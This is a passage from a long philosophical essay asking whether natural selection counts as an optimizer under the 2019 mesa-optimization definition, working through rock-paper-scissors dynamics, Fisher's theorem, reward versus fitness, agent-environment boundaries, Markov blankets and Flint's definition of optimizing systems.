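The payoffs also have to balance exactly for the loop to close. When each type does badly against itself, as Friedman and colleagues estimated for the lizards, the loop can become an inward spiral. They argue that the final mix of colours is evolutionarily stable, meaning that selection removes small departures from it. If so, under the continuous replicator equation, the product o^0.38 · b^0.40 · y^0.22, where o, b and y are the colours' shares, rises from any start with all three colours until the population reaches that mix. In constant weather, such a population would therefore have a score that keeps rising along its path, although nothing on the outcrop computes it.

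### A fixed function that falls

Someone who favours the wide boundary can account for even the perfect cycle, because the fitness of rock changes but the rule for calculating it, s − p, does not. More generally, one can write fitness as a fixed function F(type, state), where the state covers the whole population and its surroundings. The wide boundary encloses that entire state, so a "moving target" is only a change in one of the function's inputs.

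This disposes of the complaint that there is no single function. But the existence of a function doesn't mean that the system moves towards high values of it. Suppose that cooperators and defectors meet at random. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when the types meet the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If x is the share of defectors, then

f_C = 3(1 − x), f_D = 5(1 − x) + x = 5 − 4x, f̄ = 3 − x − x².

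| Share of defectors | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The defector's advantage is 2 − x, which is always at least 1, so defectors spread in any population that starts with both types. As they spread, mean fitness keeps falling towards 1. A defector in the final population has about a third of the fitness that a cooperator had at the start.

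Unlike the population playing rock-paper-scissors, this one moves toward a definite end state, and its share of defectors is a score that never falls. At every moment selection favours the type with the higher value of F, yet fitness steadily declines as the population moves into states where F is low for everyone. It therefore makes little sense to call the whole system an optimizer of fitness.

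### Fisher's theorem

In his fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, R. A. Fisher claimed that an organism's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Biologists long took this to mean that mean fitness always rises. Drozhzhin and colleagues say that this reading is correct only for symmetric payoffs, where two types that meet gain the same amount. (The mean also rises when fitnesses are constant, like the beetles'.) Defectors break the symmetry because they gain 5 from an encounter in which the cooperator gets nothing, so mean fitness need not rise.

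George Price proposed a different reading in 1972. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, explains that Price divided any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to environmental change. Price thought that Fisher had meant "just the fraction of this due to natural selection". In the replicator equation, the rule for differentiating a product separates the two parts:

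df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ · dxᵢ/dt + Σ xᵢ · dfᵢ/dt.

The first sum is again the variance in fitness, which is never negative. The second is the average change in the types' own fitnesses, which was zero for the beetles. When half the population defects, the first sum is 0.5625 and the second is −1.3125, so mean fitness falls at a rate of 0.75. In the rock-paper-scissors population of 60%, 30% and 10%, the sums are 0.108 and −0.108, so they cancel and mean fitness does not change.

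Fisher's own version of the theorem concerns genes, and its variance is the part that comes from adding up the average effects of individual gene variants. Suppose one variant helps beetles only if they also carry a second. As the second becomes rarer, the average effect of the first falls, even if the trees, birds and weather stay the same. The mathematician Warren Ewens and the philosopher Samir Okasha defend a reading like Price's, in which Fisher counted such changes in the genetic background as changes in the environment. Okasha accepts that this reading makes the theorem true, but he thinks its importance for biology depends on whether we should define the environment so broadly.

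The theorem therefore also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Fisher obtained a quantity that selection always increases by drawing a boundary even tighter than the narrow one, around single gene variants, with the rest of the genome outside. A wide boundary brings the second sum inside the system and removes the guarantee. Someone who wants natural selection to optimize fitness can get a fixed function by including everything in the system, or a guaranteed increase by counting nearly everything as environment, but in general no single boundary provides both.

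The guaranteed increase also can't show that selection has a target, because it follows from an identity that holds for any population. LaGatta proves that the part of the change in relative fitness due to selection equals the variance in relative fitness. If we measure fitness by actual offspring, this would be true even of beetles whose breeding depended only on where lightning struck. According to LaGatta, Nowak and Highfield criticized Price's equation as a tautology, and Frank replied that its generality is a strength. Frank's reply is reasonable if the equation is used only for accounting.

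### The long run in a variable world

Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, offer a different quantity for selection to maximize. They treat each type as a probabilistic model of its environment. A type s assigns a probability p(e|s) to each environmental state e, and its fitness in that state is proportional to this probability. Over a long history, the average growth rate of type s is

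ln α − H − D_s.

Here ln α depends on how rich the environment is, and H on how unpredictable it is. Both are the same for all types. D_s measures the mismatch between the type's probabilities and the real ones, and is zero when they agree. The type with the smallest mismatch grows fastest.

Suppose that 70% of years are wet. One type doubles in wet years and halves in dry ones, and another does the reverse. In the terms of Bettencourt and colleagues, the first assigns a probability of 4/5 to wet years and the second 1/5. Their mismatches with the actual frequency are about 0.028 and 0.583. The difference is 0.555, so the wet-year type grows relative to the other by an average factor of about e^0.555 ≈ 1.74 per year. After 70 wet and 30 dry years, it has multiplied by 2^40 while the other has shrunk by the same factor.

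Bettencourt and colleagues conclude from such results that long-run selection maximizes the mutual information between population and environment, meaning how much information each carries about the other. They assume asexual reproduction, one set of genes per organism, discrete generations, selection acting alone, and an environment whose statistics stay constant. Even under these strict assumptions, the conclusion looks too general, because in the example one type takes over, and a population with only one type carries no information about whether a year was wet. In their own example with two tasks, the maximum is reached when everyone does the task that suits the current state, which fits individuals who can switch tasks better than it fits inherited types.

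They also point out that in games the population itself becomes the environment. Its statistics may then change, so the result doesn't give the rock-paper-scissors population a fixed target. Where the assumptions hold, the type with the smallest mismatch is a fixed target, but nothing in the process has to calculate the mismatch. One could perhaps say that the wet-year type represents the weather, but that doesn't make it a score for types.

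### Climbing locally

Another reader of Fowler's post accepted that evolution may have no global target but argued that it still optimizes locally. When a population's surroundings change slowly enough, the variants in each generation sample the local slope, and the population moves along it much as a network does in gradient descent. Some lineages, such as the coelacanth and the horseshoe crab, seem to have found very stable positions. The reader compared a changing environment to changing training data. The measure of error stays the same, but the direction of improvement depends on the current data, and presenting the data in a bad order could make the training go in circles.

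Fowler replied that this was close to what he had meant by the Lazy River, where the ball also seems to move downhill at each point. The reader is right about slow changes from outside, such as a gradually warming or cooling climate, but when a population changes its own conditions, they change as fast as selection acts. At 50% defectors, the loss from changing conditions is more than twice the gain credited to selection. A population's fitness is sure to rise only if the effects of its own composition are small compared with the advantages that stay constant.

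Drozhzhin and colleagues make a different slow-change assumption, that the payoffs themselves evolve much more slowly than the shares. In the systems they study, no type dies out, and mean fitness averaged over time equals its equilibrium value even if the shares cycle forever. They then adjust the payoffs step by step, and mean fitness at equilibrium rises. A cycling population could improve in this sense. But they choose each adjustment to raise mean fitness, so their simulations illustrate, but don't test, the assumption that evolution works this way.

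### Opponents that change

AlphaZero was the example that most weakened Fowler's confidence. His correspondent pointed out that because AlphaZero trains against itself, it faces a slightly different opponent at each step, so the best way to play keeps changing even though the objective is always checkmate. Similarly, one could say that the objective of evolution is always inclusive genetic fitness, while the traits that achieve it vary. AlphaZero did converge on very strong play, but the correspondent considered this an interesting finding rather than something the set-up guaranteed.

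Fowler agreed that this training should count as optimization under any reasonable definition, and that a similar process could get stuck in a loop on a variant of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always adopts the best reply to its latest opponent will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, even though the rule for winning in its code doesn't change.

Another reader mentioned generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network, the generator, learns to produce outputs such as pictures that fool a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. According to this reader, the two networks can get stuck in a loop in which the generator produces a single successful output, the discriminator memorizes it, and the generator switches to another, eventually returning to the first.

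A pair of numbers can show the same behaviour. Let one player control x and adjust it to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and adjusts it to raise xy. If both follow the slope, then

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

x² + y² changes at a rate of 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so it stays constant. From (1, 0), the pair (x, y) circles through (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) and returns to its start. A program can calculate xy at every step, and both players can use it, without either making lasting progress.

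The five-bit program needs only a new scoring function to behave in a similar way. Let each member of its population be the word "rock", "paper" or "scissors":

```
beats = {"rock": "scissors", "paper": "rock", "scissors": "paper"}
def score(s):
    wins = sum(beats[s] == t for t in population)
    losses = sum(beats[t] == s for t in population)
    return 1 + (wins - losses) / len(population)
```

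With 60 rocks, 30 papers and 10 scissors, the scores are 0.8, 1.5 and 0.7. If the program copies in proportion to score, the expected numbers in the next generation are 48, 45 and 7, and about 30, 63 and 7 in the one after that. Paper spreads until scissors has the advantage, then scissors spreads until rock does, and the cycle repeats. Because the program works in whole generations, the swings tend to widen, and a finite population will eventually lose a type unless mutation restores it.

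This program passes the tests of location, use, change and error as clearly as the original did. It stores a score for each member and uses the scores to choose parents. Reversing the three entries in `beats` makes the population cycle in the opposite direction, and a miscount would produce a wrong score. But the program has no fixed target, because its scores depend on the current population, a feature Fowler thought no internal representation could have.

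His own example of human feedback illustrates the same point. He imagines raters who prefer lighter prose after reading dense jargon, and more formal prose after reading something light. Developers could capture this preference by training a reward model that takes the previous text into account. The language model might then alternate between styles forever, with an explicit score guiding every update.

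### Fixed targets and represented objectives

A fixed target and a represented objective are therefore separate requirements, and a system can have either without the other.

| | A represented score guides the process | No represented score guides the process |
|---|---|---|
| The same options score best throughout | The five-bit program | Beetles with constant fitnesses |
| What scores best depends on the current population | The rock-paper-scissors program, AlphaZero's training | Side-blotched lizards |

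The 2019 definition includes only the second requirement. It doesn't require the same options to keep scoring high or the scores to rise over time, so cycles don't disqualify natural selection. Selection has a fixed target in the beetles' case, but they still fail the representation clause for the same reason as the lizards.

Fowler's argument does show that representing fitness would not guarantee lasting progress towards anything. Even if every lizard carried an accurate and constantly updated fitness score, and females mated strictly according to it, the colours could still cycle. Anyone who thinks an optimizer should make lasting progress has to add that as a further condition. That condition would admit the beetles but exclude the rock-paper-scissors program, even though its scoring code is as explicit as any in this comparison.

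## Whether the choice of boundary is arbitrary

The rock-paper-scissors program counts as a system with an explicit score only because people usually treat the whole program as the system. If we draw the boundary around its population of words instead, the scoring code is outside, and the words depend on their surroundings as much as beetles do. Genetic algorithms therefore have the same difficulty as natural selection, and a critic who calls the wide boundary a trick should explain why the boundary around the program isn't one too.

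The table applies the 2019 definition to three boundaries for each process, with the five-bit program as the genetic algorithm.

| Boundary | Represented objective inside it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The strings alone | None | Not an optimizer |
| The whole program | The scores and the line that computes them | Optimizer |
| The program and its programmer | The same scores, and what the programmer wants | Optimizer, perhaps twice over |
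| The gene pool alone | None | Not an optimizer |
| The population and its habitat | None that selection uses | Not an optimizer |
| The Earth | None that natural selection uses, though people and computers use many | Depends on whether any search on Earth will do |

Widening the boundary from the strings to the program changes the verdict for the genetic algorithm, but widening it from the gene pool to the habitat doesn't change the verdict for natural selection, because the habitat determines fitness without representing it. A boundary around the whole Earth would include represented objectives, but they belong to other searches, such as a dog breeder's. Including the programmer in the genetic algorithm's boundary can also add a second objective. If she wants a timetable that teachers will like and her code only counts clashes, the boundary contains both objectives, and she may be searching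 for a better scoring function while the program searches for a timetable. The definition doesn't settle which objective is the system's.

### Three complaints about boundaries

Someone who says that the boundary makes the definition arbitrary could mean any of three things:

- The verdict changes with the boundary.
- Nothing favours one boundary over another.
- The change matters, because people want to draw conclusions from the verdict.

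The verdict on whether something is an optimizer can change with the boundary without contradiction. The strings and the program are different things, so one can be an optimizer while the other is not, just as a car has an engine but its left door doesn't. There would be a contradiction only if the same thing, with the same boundary, received two verdicts.

Whether the change matters depends on what people do with the verdict. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example in which the change causes trouble. A program that learns a video game often shrinks the picture of the screen before using it. One can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program behaves identically either way. But the optimal value function, which gives the best total reward obtainable after each action in each state, will generally differ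 because the states differ.

Jiang's smallest case has two equally likely situations, A and B, and a single action that earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell them apart and predicts 0.5. If we count the blurring of A and B as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5. The prediction is then exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If we count the blurring as part of the learner, the prediction misses by 0.5 in each situation. The mean squared error is 0.25, and the guarantee drops to

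0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5.

Yet the learner has only one action and earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions. Jiang fixes this by restating the theory so that it describes situations only by the learner's own predictions, which are the same wherever the boundary lies. The guarantee is then 0.5 in both cases.

A reader of Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* described a related case in which a program searches for a plan using a wrong model of the world. The search may reliably find the plan that scores best on the model, even though the plan achieves nothing outside the computer. Whether the program succeeds at optimizing then depends on whether the boundary includes only the computer or also the world outside, so anyone who relies on the plan needs to know which boundary a claim of success refers to.

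A verdict about whether a system is an optimizer could mislead people in a similar way. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and estimates how good positions are, and separate code uses both to look ahead. The network and the code together plainly perform a search, though the network alone may not. An engineer who inspected only the network and concluded that no optimizer was present would be wrong about the system she was about to run. She could avoid this mistake by asking about the right system, provided that something makes one boundary better than another.

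### If any boundary will do

Calling something an optimizer if it meets the criteria under at least one boundary would avoid the need to choose, but it would also make a bottle cap an optimizer. A boundary around the cap and its designer contains both a search and a represented objective, yet Hubinger and colleagues used the bottle cap as their standard example of something that is not an optimizer.

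The example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits it to Demski. One of Filan's readers proposed calling a thing like the bottle cap "downstream from an optimizer" of some quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be without the thing. Filan replied that natural selection and the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. The reader added that the thing must also come causally after the optimizer. The amended definition treats the cap as a product of the designer's search, which is a good reason not to treat the cap and the designer as one optimizer.

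The rule would also erase the distinction the 2019 paper was written to draw. We can draw a boundary around any trained model and the program that trained it, and the training program searches for models that score well. So every trained model would count as an optimizer, including an image classifier that does no searching itself.

### The smallest system that contains the search and its objective

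A better rule, which none of the writers discussed here proposes, is to identify the process that selects among options, find the representation of an objective that this process uses, and draw the boundary around the smallest system that contains both. If the process uses no such representation, no boundary makes it an optimizer under the 2019 definition. Alex Flint's rule in *The ground of optimization* is the most similar. It also puts both what optimizes and what it optimizes inside the boundary, but doesn't require a represented objective.

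For the bottle cap, the smallest system that contains both the search and the aim of keeping the water in is the designer, perhaps with her sketches, but not the cap. For the five-bit program, it is the strings, the scoring line and the selection line, without the programmer. AlphaEvolve's smallest system includes the user's evaluation file but not the user. When a program draws pictures and a person clicks on her favourites, the system has to include the person, because the program doesn't contain her taste. The rule gives no boundary for the beetles, because selection in the forest uses no represented objective.

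The rule has weaknesses. If a program keeps a spare copy of its scoring code and uses either copy at random, two equally small systems qualify. The five-bit program can't run without electricity, so someone has to decide that the power station is a condition of the search and not part of it. We also have to know which representation a search uses before we can apply the rule, so it can't settle disputes about explicit representation. But it keeps the choice of boundary from determining the verdict. The word "within" then specifies where to look for an optimizer, and a trained network is one if the smallest system fits inside it. AlphaZero's look-ahead search doesn't fit inside its network, because the search code lies outside.

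### What the system controls

In reinforcement learning, the environment includes anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. A robot's motors and an animal's muscles are therefore part of the environment, even though they are inside the body. So is the calculation of rewards, because it defines the agent's task. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. Someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works, for example, and still be unable to solve it.

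Sutton and Barto let the boundary vary with the purpose. In a complicated robot, one agent's high-level decisions may be part of the situation that a lower-level agent faces. In an exercise, they ask where to draw the line for a driver, whose actions could be defined as pressing the pedals, twitching her muscles, applying torque to the tyres or choosing where to go. They also ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. Their answer in the chapter is that the line follows once someone has chosen the states, actions and rewards of a particular task.

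The rule of control places a genetic algorithm's objective outside the algorithm, because neither the five-bit strings nor the selection code can change the line that scores the strings. Beetles can't change the birds at will either, so the rule treats the two processes alike. But it would exclude ordinary learning algorithms from the 2019 definition, and Hubinger and colleagues clearly meant to include them. The rule identifies what a learner must take as given, and an optimizer usually has to take its objective as given.

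In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the boundary can shift as an agent gains control of its surroundings. Beavers gain some control when they dam a stream, and the pond then affects which beavers do well. But they can't decide what counts as reproductive success, so even a shifting boundary leaves the fitness criterion outside.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats the utility function, which scores whole histories of the world, as external to both the agent and its environment. The function is part of the designer's statement of the problem, and the agent may or may not represent it explicitly. This suits engineering, where there is a designer, but in a wild forest nobody states the problem.

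### A critic inside the animal

An animal's reward signals arise inside it, for example in its dopamine system. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) therefore calls the usual picture of reinforcement learning seriously misleading as a guide to animals, because it places the "critic" that evaluates behaviour and sends rewards in the outside world. The paper divides the environment into an external and an internal part and puts the critic in the internal part, which is inside the organism but outside the learning agent. A follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, adds that psychologists distinguish rewards, such as food, from the reward signals that neurons produce. Some disagreement about where reward is located may therefore be about what the word "reward" means.

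The 2009 paper also keeps reward separate from fitness. In one experiment, a simulated creature lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it wasn't hungry added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty creature couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Creatures that learned from these rewards gained more fitness than those whose rewards depended on hunger alone, because the penalty for thirst helped them learn to drink.

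The researchers searched through reward functions, using fitness to compare them. Each creature's learning was a second search, for how to behave, guided by its rewards. A boundary around the creature contains its reward function but not the fitness function, and a boundary around the whole simulation contains both. The smallest-system rule gives each search its own boundary.

Natural selection corresponds to the search through reward functions, except that no code adds 1 to a creature's fitness. An animal's reward system may itself be a represented objective. If so, moving the boundary inward to the animal would reveal an optimizer, but that optimizer would be the animal's learning process, not natural selection.

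### Where a local change makes a difference

Another approach is to interfere with a system and see what stops it from optimizing. *Optimizer*, an entry in a wiki by the research group Dovetail, compares two states of the world that differ in only one region. If one state leads to optimization and the other doesn't, this is good evidence that the optimization is due to that region. However, according to the entry, optimization can occur under most definitions without a separate thing that does the optimizing, as Fowler said of evolution.

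In the five-bit program, giving all the strings equal weights stops the optimization, so the test picks out the scoring and selection lines, but cutting the power also stops it. In the forest, selection for brown would end if birds stopped eating beetles or if young beetles no longer resembled their parents. The regions that matter there include much of the population and its habitat, and none of them is a likely place for an objective.

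Filan's post gives another problem case for the test. Without his liver he would die and earn nothing, so a simple test of local changes would attribute his growing bank balance to his liver. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing the balance. The test finds what a process needs to continue, which includes much more than the part that sets its direction. Requiring the new target to match the altered part, as in the earlier test of change, rules out the liver and the power station.

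The wiki entry has its own caveat, which is that changing any single part can leave the optimization intact while changing several parts together stops it. Suppose a program has two copies of its scoring code and switches to the second if the first fails. Disabling either copy alone has no effect, so someone who tested one part at a time might conclude that the scoring code didn't matter. An investigator would have to test combinations of parts, and a system with only 20 parts has 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) non-empty combinations.

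The entry also notes that a region that works as an optimizer may stop working if someone moves it or changes its surroundings, and that one could measure its robustness by how much change it tolerates. The five-bit program selects for 1s on any computer that runs Python. If someone moves a mixed population of beetles from a forest of brown bark to a field of green leaves, selection continues but now favours green. The program keeps its target when it moves, which is a reason, beyond habit, to draw the boundary around it. Evolved circuits are a harder case because their ranking depends partly on the chip.

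### Statistical boundaries

Some theorists hope to find boundaries in the statistics of a system. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If x is the state of the inside, y the state of the outside and b the state of the blanket, then

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) · p(y | b).

Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a network of seven variables. The blanket of variable 5 consists of its direct causes, 2 and 3, its direct effects, 6 and 7, and variable 4, another cause of those effects. Once we know these, variable 1 provides no further information about variable 5.

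Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statistical inference. Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of how living things maintain themselves, uses them as the boundaries of organisms. *Multiscale integration* presents them as a principled account of what belongs to a system, and gives a cell's membrane as an example.

Blankets seem too common to tell us which row of the table to choose. In the five-bit program, the scores and the random numbers separate the choice of parents from the scoring line, because together they determine which strings the program chooses. The program as a whole interacts with the rest of the world through its inputs and outputs. A beetle does so through its surface and sense organs, and we could try to define a blanket for the forest from the light, water and animals that cross its edge.

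Supporters of the theory accept that there are many blankets. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe blankets inside blankets, from the parts of a cell to elements of an organism's surroundings. *Answering Schrödinger's question* mentions both the surface of a cell and "carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web". Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge that even coupled pendulums have blankets, so they add that an autonomous organism must be able to adjust how it interacts with its environment. That condition may separate organisms from pendulums, but it doesn't determine whether the right system for natural selection is a population or a forest.

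According to *One person's modus ponens* (2022), mathematicians have proved that nearly all systems with enough variables have blankets, if "soft" blankets that don't seal perfectly are allowed. The claim was a reply to critics who said that some interesting systems have none. If the claim is right, the existence of a blanket gives us little reason to prefer one boundary to another. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the assumption, made in the theory's early literature, that a blanket arises wherever the inside and outside have no direct connections. This may not hold in systems that are out of equilibrium, such as living things.

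Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the mathematics cannot establish real boundaries without further philosophical premises. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries. *The empire strikes back* (2021) answers that these are one idea in two mathematical settings, static inference and random processes that unfold over time. This may show that the two uses are consistent, but it doesn't single out one blanket among many. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, which also works within the theory, describes a blanket as something "we use to stipulatively individuate a system". If we stipulate the system this way, we can't use the blanket to justify our choice of boundary.

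Markov blankets also don't fit the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) counts two objects as equivalent if replacing the inside of the first with the inside of the second doesn't change the statistics of the boundary. If the boundary of the five-bit program reveals only which strings become parents, the version that never counts 1s is equivalent to the version that does, although only one of them has an explicitly represented objective. Kirchhoff and colleagues likewise say that a fish's body can be a model of the water it lives in without representing it. So even with a reliable way to find blankets, we would have to check separately whether a system meets the representation clause.

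### Otto's notebook

Philosophers of mind have had a similar dispute about where a mind ends. In a 1998 paper, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he carries. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that his belief about the address is therefore partly in the notebook. Their argument doesn't extend to every useful object, because it depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily and trusting its entries without checking them.

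Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that being coupled to a process doesn't make something part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends and straightens with the temperature of the room, but the bending doesn't extend into the room. They also held that thinking requires representations whose meaning doesn't come from people's conventions, but the words in a notebook get their meaning from those conventions.

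AlphaEvolve's evaluation file resembles Otto's notebook. The engine relies on it constantly, so the user having written it separately seems a poor reason to leave it out of the system. A habitat is also constantly coupled to its population, but if Adams and Aizawa are right, that coupling doesn't show that the habitat is part of the evolving system. Someone who prefers the wide boundary needs another reason, such as an interest in how beavers and ponds change each other.

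Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their argument does little to support counting natural selection as an optimizer. It gives a reason to include some external representations in a system, such as the address in Otto's notebook, but the forest holds no comparable record for selection to use. Adams and Aizawa require representations to have meaning that doesn't depend on conventions, which would also exclude the scoring line of a genetic algorithm. But they proposed this as a condition on thinking, and the 2019 definition doesn't require an optimizer to think.

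### Relative to a frame

Perhaps there is no uniquely correct boundary to find. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency, meaning its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, is relative to a reference frame. They start from an account by Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of them. They then argue that none of these can be established without a prior commitment:

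- A person with a stick, an example from Niels Bohr, has at least two plausible boundaries, one with the stick inside and one with it outside.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables someone includes in a causal model.
- A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could be said to have that as its goal, so someone needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
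- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Since agency requires all four properties, Abel and colleagues conclude that it depends on all four commitments. They expect this to hold however people refine the definition of agency. They give no formal proof and leave a precise definition of a frame to later work.

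The argument does show that the question "Is this an optimizer?" is incomplete until someone specifies the system. The rows of the table are answers to different questions, so they don't conflict. The 2019 definition partly avoids the problem about goals because it requires an objective that the system represents, rather than one that an observer finds useful. But anyone who applies it still needs a standard for what counts as explicit. Someone who drops the use test and accepts any structure that correlates with reproductive success will get a different answer for the forest, even with the same boundary.

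Abel and colleagues also call the choice of these commitments arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from the commitments being needed. Velocity is relative without being arbitrary in any troubling sense. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 30. Her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Once we choose a frame, we can't also choose her velocity. There can also be good reasons to use a particular frame. Her distance from the dining car depends on her speed along the train, while her arrival time depends mainly on the train's speed along the track. Some facts, such as whether she bumps into another passenger, are the same in both frames.

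Abel and colleagues allow for such reasons. They discuss Dennett's view that understanding a system as an agent is sometimes most useful, and suggest that frames could be chosen by how well they help us predict or explain. "Arbitrary" may therefore mean only that the commitment is independent of the property being measured. If so, the choice can still be good or bad for a given purpose. A boundary around the strings is a bad choice for someone who wants to change what the five-bit program selects for, because it leaves out the line of code they would need to edit.

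The comparison with velocity is limited. A passenger can add 30 to her speed along the train to get her speed along the track, but no formula converts a verdict about the strings into a verdict about the program. Someone has to look at what the new boundary encloses. Still, the program's selection line uses the scores to choose parents under either description. In the forest, selection uses no represented score for fitness, wherever the boundary is drawn. Anyone who wants to call natural selection an optimizer therefore has to relax the requirement of explicit representation.

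## Definitions that do not require a represented objective

A definition that does not require an explicitly represented objective can easily include natural selection, but it is harder to exclude balls, toasters and anything else that reliably ends up in the same state. The alternative definitions come mostly from LessWrong posts, often written with the 2019 paper in mind, and each has its own difficulty with where to draw the system boundary.

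### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a physically closed system that tends towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. The definition applies to the whole system, including both what optimizes and what is optimized, rather than to a separate optimizer. It doesn't refer to objectives, representations or search.

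One of Flint's examples is a program that finds √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². The slope is 4x(x² − 2), and each round subtracts a thousandth of it:

x ← x − 0.004·x(x² − 2).

Someone can overwrite x while the program is running, and the program will still end at √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. With Flint's step size, every start from 0.1 to 15 leads to √2, but 16 leads to −√2 and 100 makes x grow ever larger in magnitude, contrary to his claim that x can start at any number. Flint says that a system pushed beyond the edge of its basin "dies".

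"The Ground of Optimization" compares optimizing systems in three ways. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it working as well as before.

A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom even if someone pushes it on the way, but a barrier will stop it, and no microscopic change will make it roll somewhere else. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. It also makes the system dual, meaning that one part does the optimizing and the other is optimized. Flipping the sign of a calculation in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point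 instead. The robot also adds new weaknesses, since one wrong bit in its memory may disable it. A tree is robust, since it can grow back from a stump, but it is not dual, because no part of it optimizes the rest. Changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells.

### Which evolving populations qualify

Flint mentions natural selection only as the process that may have produced the tree, but his definition is easy to apply to it. Beetles with constant fitnesses form an optimizing system if the boundary includes the forest, because the population tends towards all brown from any mixture that contains brown beetles. If someone makes half of a 99% brown population green, it will be 99% brown again after about 48 generations. The five-bit program, the version that never counts 1s and the inverse-square-root line also qualify, so the definition avoids the odd results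 that the representation clause produces for programs that do the same thing.

The idealized rock-paper-scissors population doesn't qualify as an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old loop after a disturbance. If someone changes the mix from 60%, 30% and 10% to 50%, 30% and 20%, the product of the shares rises from 0.018 to 0.03, which puts the population on a new loop. Flint denies that a satellite is an optimizing system for the same reason, since a push leaves it in a new orbit. (He later gives a satellite as an example of a cycle that serves as a target, which seems to be a slip.) The side-blotched lizards would qualify in constant weather if Friedman and colleagues are right that their cycles spiral inwards.

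A population of cooperators and defectors also qualifies, since defectors take over from any mixture and would do so again if someone reintroduced cooperators. But the target is a population in which everyone has low fitness. Under Flint's definition, natural selection can therefore be an optimizing system without optimizing fitness.

Evolving populations are retargetable only in a limited sense. A mutation in a single beetle egg could redirect the whole population if it produced a third colour that birds overlook even more often. Redirecting a tree would take a larger change. But the new colour has to be one that already does well in that forest, whereas the programmer who edits the scoring line can choose almost any target.

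Even a definition that puts everything inside the system has a boundary problem. A forest cut off from the sun would soon die, and any closed system eventually runs out of usable energy. Flint suggests either treating the power source as external or judging the system only up to some time T. Both fixes are reasonable, but the first leaves the sun outside the boundary even though every beetle's reproduction depends on it.

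Flint's approach also has a drawback for anyone who wants to know, as Hubinger and colleagues did in the 2019 paper, whether a trained network is an optimizer. A network is one part of a larger system, and Flint thinks we should ask only about the whole system because questions about its parts have no answer in general. He compares asking whether a person's liver is an optimizer to asking which part of a star and its planet is "doing the orbiting".

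### Toasters and starving animals

A later LessWrong post objected that Flint's definition counts toasters as optimizing systems, because bread left in an unattended toaster ends up toasted or burnt however someone arranges it. The definition also admits a rocket that burns steadily through its fuel, since it tends towards an empty tank. The post's most awkward case for the definition is an animal starving where there is no food. Its body fat falls towards zero whatever it weighs at the start, so under Flint's definition the animal and its surroundings form an optimizing system whose target is starvation.

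Flint could count the toaster as an optimizing system, because he regards optimization as a matter of degree and already counts the ball. The starving animal is harder to accept, because the definition treats whatever state a system ends up in as the system's target, even when part of the system is working to avoid that state.

Flint's definition also gives no threshold for how small a target must be. He excludes the universe because its most disordered states make up nearly all its possible states, and the bottle cap because its target is no smaller than its basin. But one reader asked whether a target would be small enough if it left out just a single state.

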